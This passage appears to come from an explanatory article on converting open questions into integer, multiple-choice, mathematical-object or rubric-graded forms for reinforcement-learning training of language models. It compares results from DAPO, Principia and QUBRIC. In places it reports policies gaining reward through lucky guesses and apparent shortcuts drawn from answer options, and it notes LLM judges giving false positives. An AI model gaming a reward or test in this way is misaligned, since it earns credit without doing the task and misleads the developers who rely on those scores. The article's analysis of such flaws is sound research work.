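The checker now only has to compare two integers. But the rewriter has to include the condition on $c$, because without it a student could write the same solution as $\frac{2+\sqrt{20}}{4}$ and correctly answer 26.

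The new question also tests something slightly different. It reveals that the solution contains a square root, and a policy that finds the right solution but makes a mistake in the addition gets no reward. The wrong solution $\frac{2+\sqrt{3}}{3}$ also gives 8, so the conversion can create false positives, though probably not many.

A developer could treat formulas in a similar way by asking for their value at one point. Instead of asking for the number of ways to choose 4 things from $n$, the question could ask for the number when $n = 10$, which is 210. But the policy could then count the cases without finding the general formula. Other answers, such as "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding", have no obvious integer to ask for.

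The DAPO team selected and converted 17,000 questions, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them scored 50% on the 2024 AIME. They didn't compare the result with training on the original questions. The AIME also uses integer answers, so the score doesn't show whether the model improved at producing other kinds of answer.

### Adding and removing options

Adding multiple-choice options lets a rule check any question, but it also rewards guessing. With four options, a random answer earns a reward a quarter of the time. If a policy works out the answer in 20% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest, it answers correctly in $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 40\%$ of attempts, so half of the rewarded responses are lucky guesses.

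If the policy guesses in all 8 responses to a question, at least one passes in 90% of groups ($1 - 0.75^8$). GRPO then strengthens whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. In the earlier formula, a false positive rate of 0.25 lowers $J$ from 1 to 0.75. With ten options instead of four, $J$ would be 0.9, and about 57% of groups would contain a lucky pass. A random guess at an integer from 0 to 999 would have a one in a thousand chance of passing.

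But guesses aren't always random. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. The extra options cut the success rate of random guessing from 25% to 10% but didn't lower the trained model's, although the two tests don't contain exactly the same questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and the right answer may stand out from them.

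This is a warning for anyone who wants to turn open tasks into multiple choice for training. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, mention one such method, Golden Goose by Lu and colleagues, which hides part of a text and asks the policy to choose the missing part. It could be applied to the earlier proof about even squares:

- **Before:** Prove that $n$ is even whenever $n^2$ is even.
- **After:** "Let $n = 2k + 1$. [Missing sentence.] So an even square can only come from an even number." Which of these four sentences is missing?

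If an open question is rewritten as multiple choice, a rule can check the chosen letter, and almost any text could supply questions. However, the policy then only has to recognise the step $n^2 = 4k^2 + 4k + 1$, while the original question required it to produce the idea of starting from an odd number.

Going the other way, Albalak and colleagues recovered some of their discarded multiple-choice questions by removing the options. Simply deleting them, as Su and colleagues did for ExamQA, can leave a question with many right answers. Albalak and colleagues therefore had a large Llama model rewrite the question too. A rewrite might look like this:

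- **Before:** Which of these numbers is prime: 21, 27, 29 or 33?
- **After:** What is the only prime number between 24 and 30?

The model also checked that each rewrite kept the original information and made sense without the options. Of the 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 88,983 had rewrites that passed these checks. The researchers then removed rewrites that their test models never solved, those that the smaller model always solved, and those that failed the ordinary filters. This left 47,010, or 40% of the original questions. Some of the unsolved questions were probably hard rather than badly rewritten, so the share of good rewrites may be higher.

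Chandak and colleagues looked for multiple-choice questions that could be used without their options and without rewriting. Human annotators read questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and judged whether each was specific enough to have a unique answer without its options. More than half failed, leaving 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The remaining questions were more often in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A developer who deletes the options and keeps only the questions that still have a unique answer would therefore tilt training towards these subjects again.

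Even when the question is clear, choosing an answer is easier than producing one. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that passed the annotators' check, models' scores fell by over 20% without the options. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found a similar drop on mathematics and engineering questions from SuperGPQA. OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 57.2%, and Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 53.7%. (They give smaller drops in the text, apparently because they compare the multiple-choice scores with averages over a wider set of questions.)

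Random guessing explains only about a third of this. If o3 could work out 57.2% of the answers and guessed among ten options for the rest, it would score about 61.5%, well short of 69.1%. The options also help a model reason. In one example, Qwen3-235B worked backwards from them to the right answer, but without them it made a false assumption and got the question wrong.

### Does practice in one format help with another?

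Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether this matters for training. Their Principia Collection contains 248,748 graduate-level questions in mathematics and physics. Each asks for a mathematical object, which can be an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. A simple example shows the idea:

- **Before:** How many integers satisfy $|x - 3| < 2$? The answer is 3.
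- **After:** For which real numbers $x$ is $|x - 3| < 2$? The answer is the interval $(1, 5)$.

The second question reveals less about the form of the reasoning and is harder to answer correctly by luck, but it is also harder to mark. A language model wrote all the Principia questions from lists of research topics and answered each question eight times. If at least five attempts agreed on an answer, it became the reference answer without a person confirming that it was right.

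To compare formats, the researchers generated two more sets on the same topics, one with numerical answers and one with multiple-choice answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each set separately. The table shows accuracy in percent on PrincipiaBench, their own test of mathematical objects, and on four existing tests.

| Format of the training questions | PrincipiaBench (objects) | SuperGPQA subset (multiple choice) | GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | AIME 2024 (integers) | AIME 2025 (integers) |
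|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.3 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Mathematical objects | 29.7 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Numbers | 27.3 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Multiple choice | 25.0 | 34.7 | 29.3 | 17.7 | 19.8 |

Training on multiple-choice questions gave the worst results on every test, including the multiple-choice ones. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that it rewarded shortcuts based on the options. Lucky guesses probably contributed too. The questions may also have been worse, since they matched the other sets only in topic.

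Training on the numerical questions worked nearly as well as training on the mathematical objects. The resulting model scored 2.3 points lower on PrincipiaBench and 4.3 points higher on the 2024 AIME, and gaps this small could be due to chance. This supports the DAPO approach, because it suggests that developers can use numerical answers without losing much. It also weakens the researchers' claim that training on mathematical objects transfers far better than training on simpler answers. They based that claim on comparing Principia with two existing datasets, which differ from it in much more than format.

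Training on Principia raised four models' scores on the 2024 AIME by 7.5 to 17.5 points. The reported range of gains on GPQA-Diamond, 12.3 to 25.5 points, leaves out the strongest model, which gained only 3.8. Three of the four were base models, which often improve a lot with any reasonable reward.

Mixing formats in one training run didn't help. A model trained on objects and numbers together averaged 29.9 across all tests, compared with 31.8 for one trained on objects alone. Training two models separately and averaging their weights worked better, at 33.2. Adding multiple-choice questions lowered the average under both approaches.

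The Principia questions are also poorly suited to checking by rule. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 13.3 to 31.8, but training with the rule-based *Math-Verify* raised it only to 16.3. With the much smaller general-verifier, the score fell to 9.5.

### Narrowing an open question

QUBRIC, a method from Amazon, rewrites open questions so that a judge has something definite to look for. Four strong models first answer the original question, and the system extracts the key points from their answers. A language model then chooses one or two key points and writes a realistic scenario in which a good answer has to include them. One of the researchers' examples is about health:

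- **Before:** What level of testosterone is safe in men?
- **After:** You are a sports medicine consultant, and an Olympic powerlifter's morning testosterone is 1,450 ng/dL. The rewritten question asks for a response to this result.

The system writes a rubric for the new question by comparing a strong model's answer with the policy's. Here the criteria include ruling out natural causes and checking whether the testosterone came from outside the body. For 10 of the 13 criteria, some of the policy's four sample answers met the criterion and others did not, so these 10 could provide a training signal.

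Adding detail to a question without the key points can make it useless for training. Another rewrite of the same question asked for the upper limit in a particular medical guideline. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so the policy would have learned nothing from them. The researchers found that rewrites like this often refer to documents that don't exist or that the policy can't read.

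A simpler alternative is to add requirements that a program can check. "Explain machine learning" might become "Explain machine learning in fewer than 100 words". Zhang and colleagues compared this approach, called AutoIF, with QUBRIC by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with each.

| Training | IFEval (checkable instructions) | Arena-Hard (difficult open prompts) | Average of three reasoning tests |
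|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.0 | 71.0 | 56.4 |
| AutoIF, checked by a program | 89.4 | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Original questions, graded with rubrics | 80.4 | 68.6 | 58.1 |
| QUBRIC | 82.3 | 76.5 | 62.7 |

With AutoIF, the policy got better at following instructions that a program can check but worse at answering difficult open questions. QUBRIC had roughly the opposite effect. A program can check whether a response meets a word limit, but that check doesn't show whether the explanation is good.

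QUBRIC still carries the risks of using a language model to apply the rubric. On 100 verdicts that people reviewed, the judge used in training agreed with the reviewers 83% of the time, and 16 of its 17 mistakes were false positives. The reviewers could see the judges' verdicts, so the real agreement may be lower. Rewriting also changes what is being asked. Someone who asks about safe testosterone levels probably wants a range, and a model trained on the rewritten question could learn to advise the powerlifter's doctor without getting better at giving a range.

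The three reasoning tests, which cover legal, moral and narrative reasoning, provide some evidence on whether practice with checkable answers helps a model defend a position. On the legal test, which requires structured arguments, QUBRIC raised the score from 54.0 to 62.8. A model trained with rule-checked mathematics also scored 54.0, so the mathematics training does not seem to have helped on this test. Each score comes from a single run, and a language model marked the legal answers. QUBRIC's gains were largest on open-ended legal writing (12.6 points) and smallest on case analysis that depends on legal knowledge (3.2 points), which suggests that the QUBRIC-trained model mainly learned to argue better rather than to recall more law.
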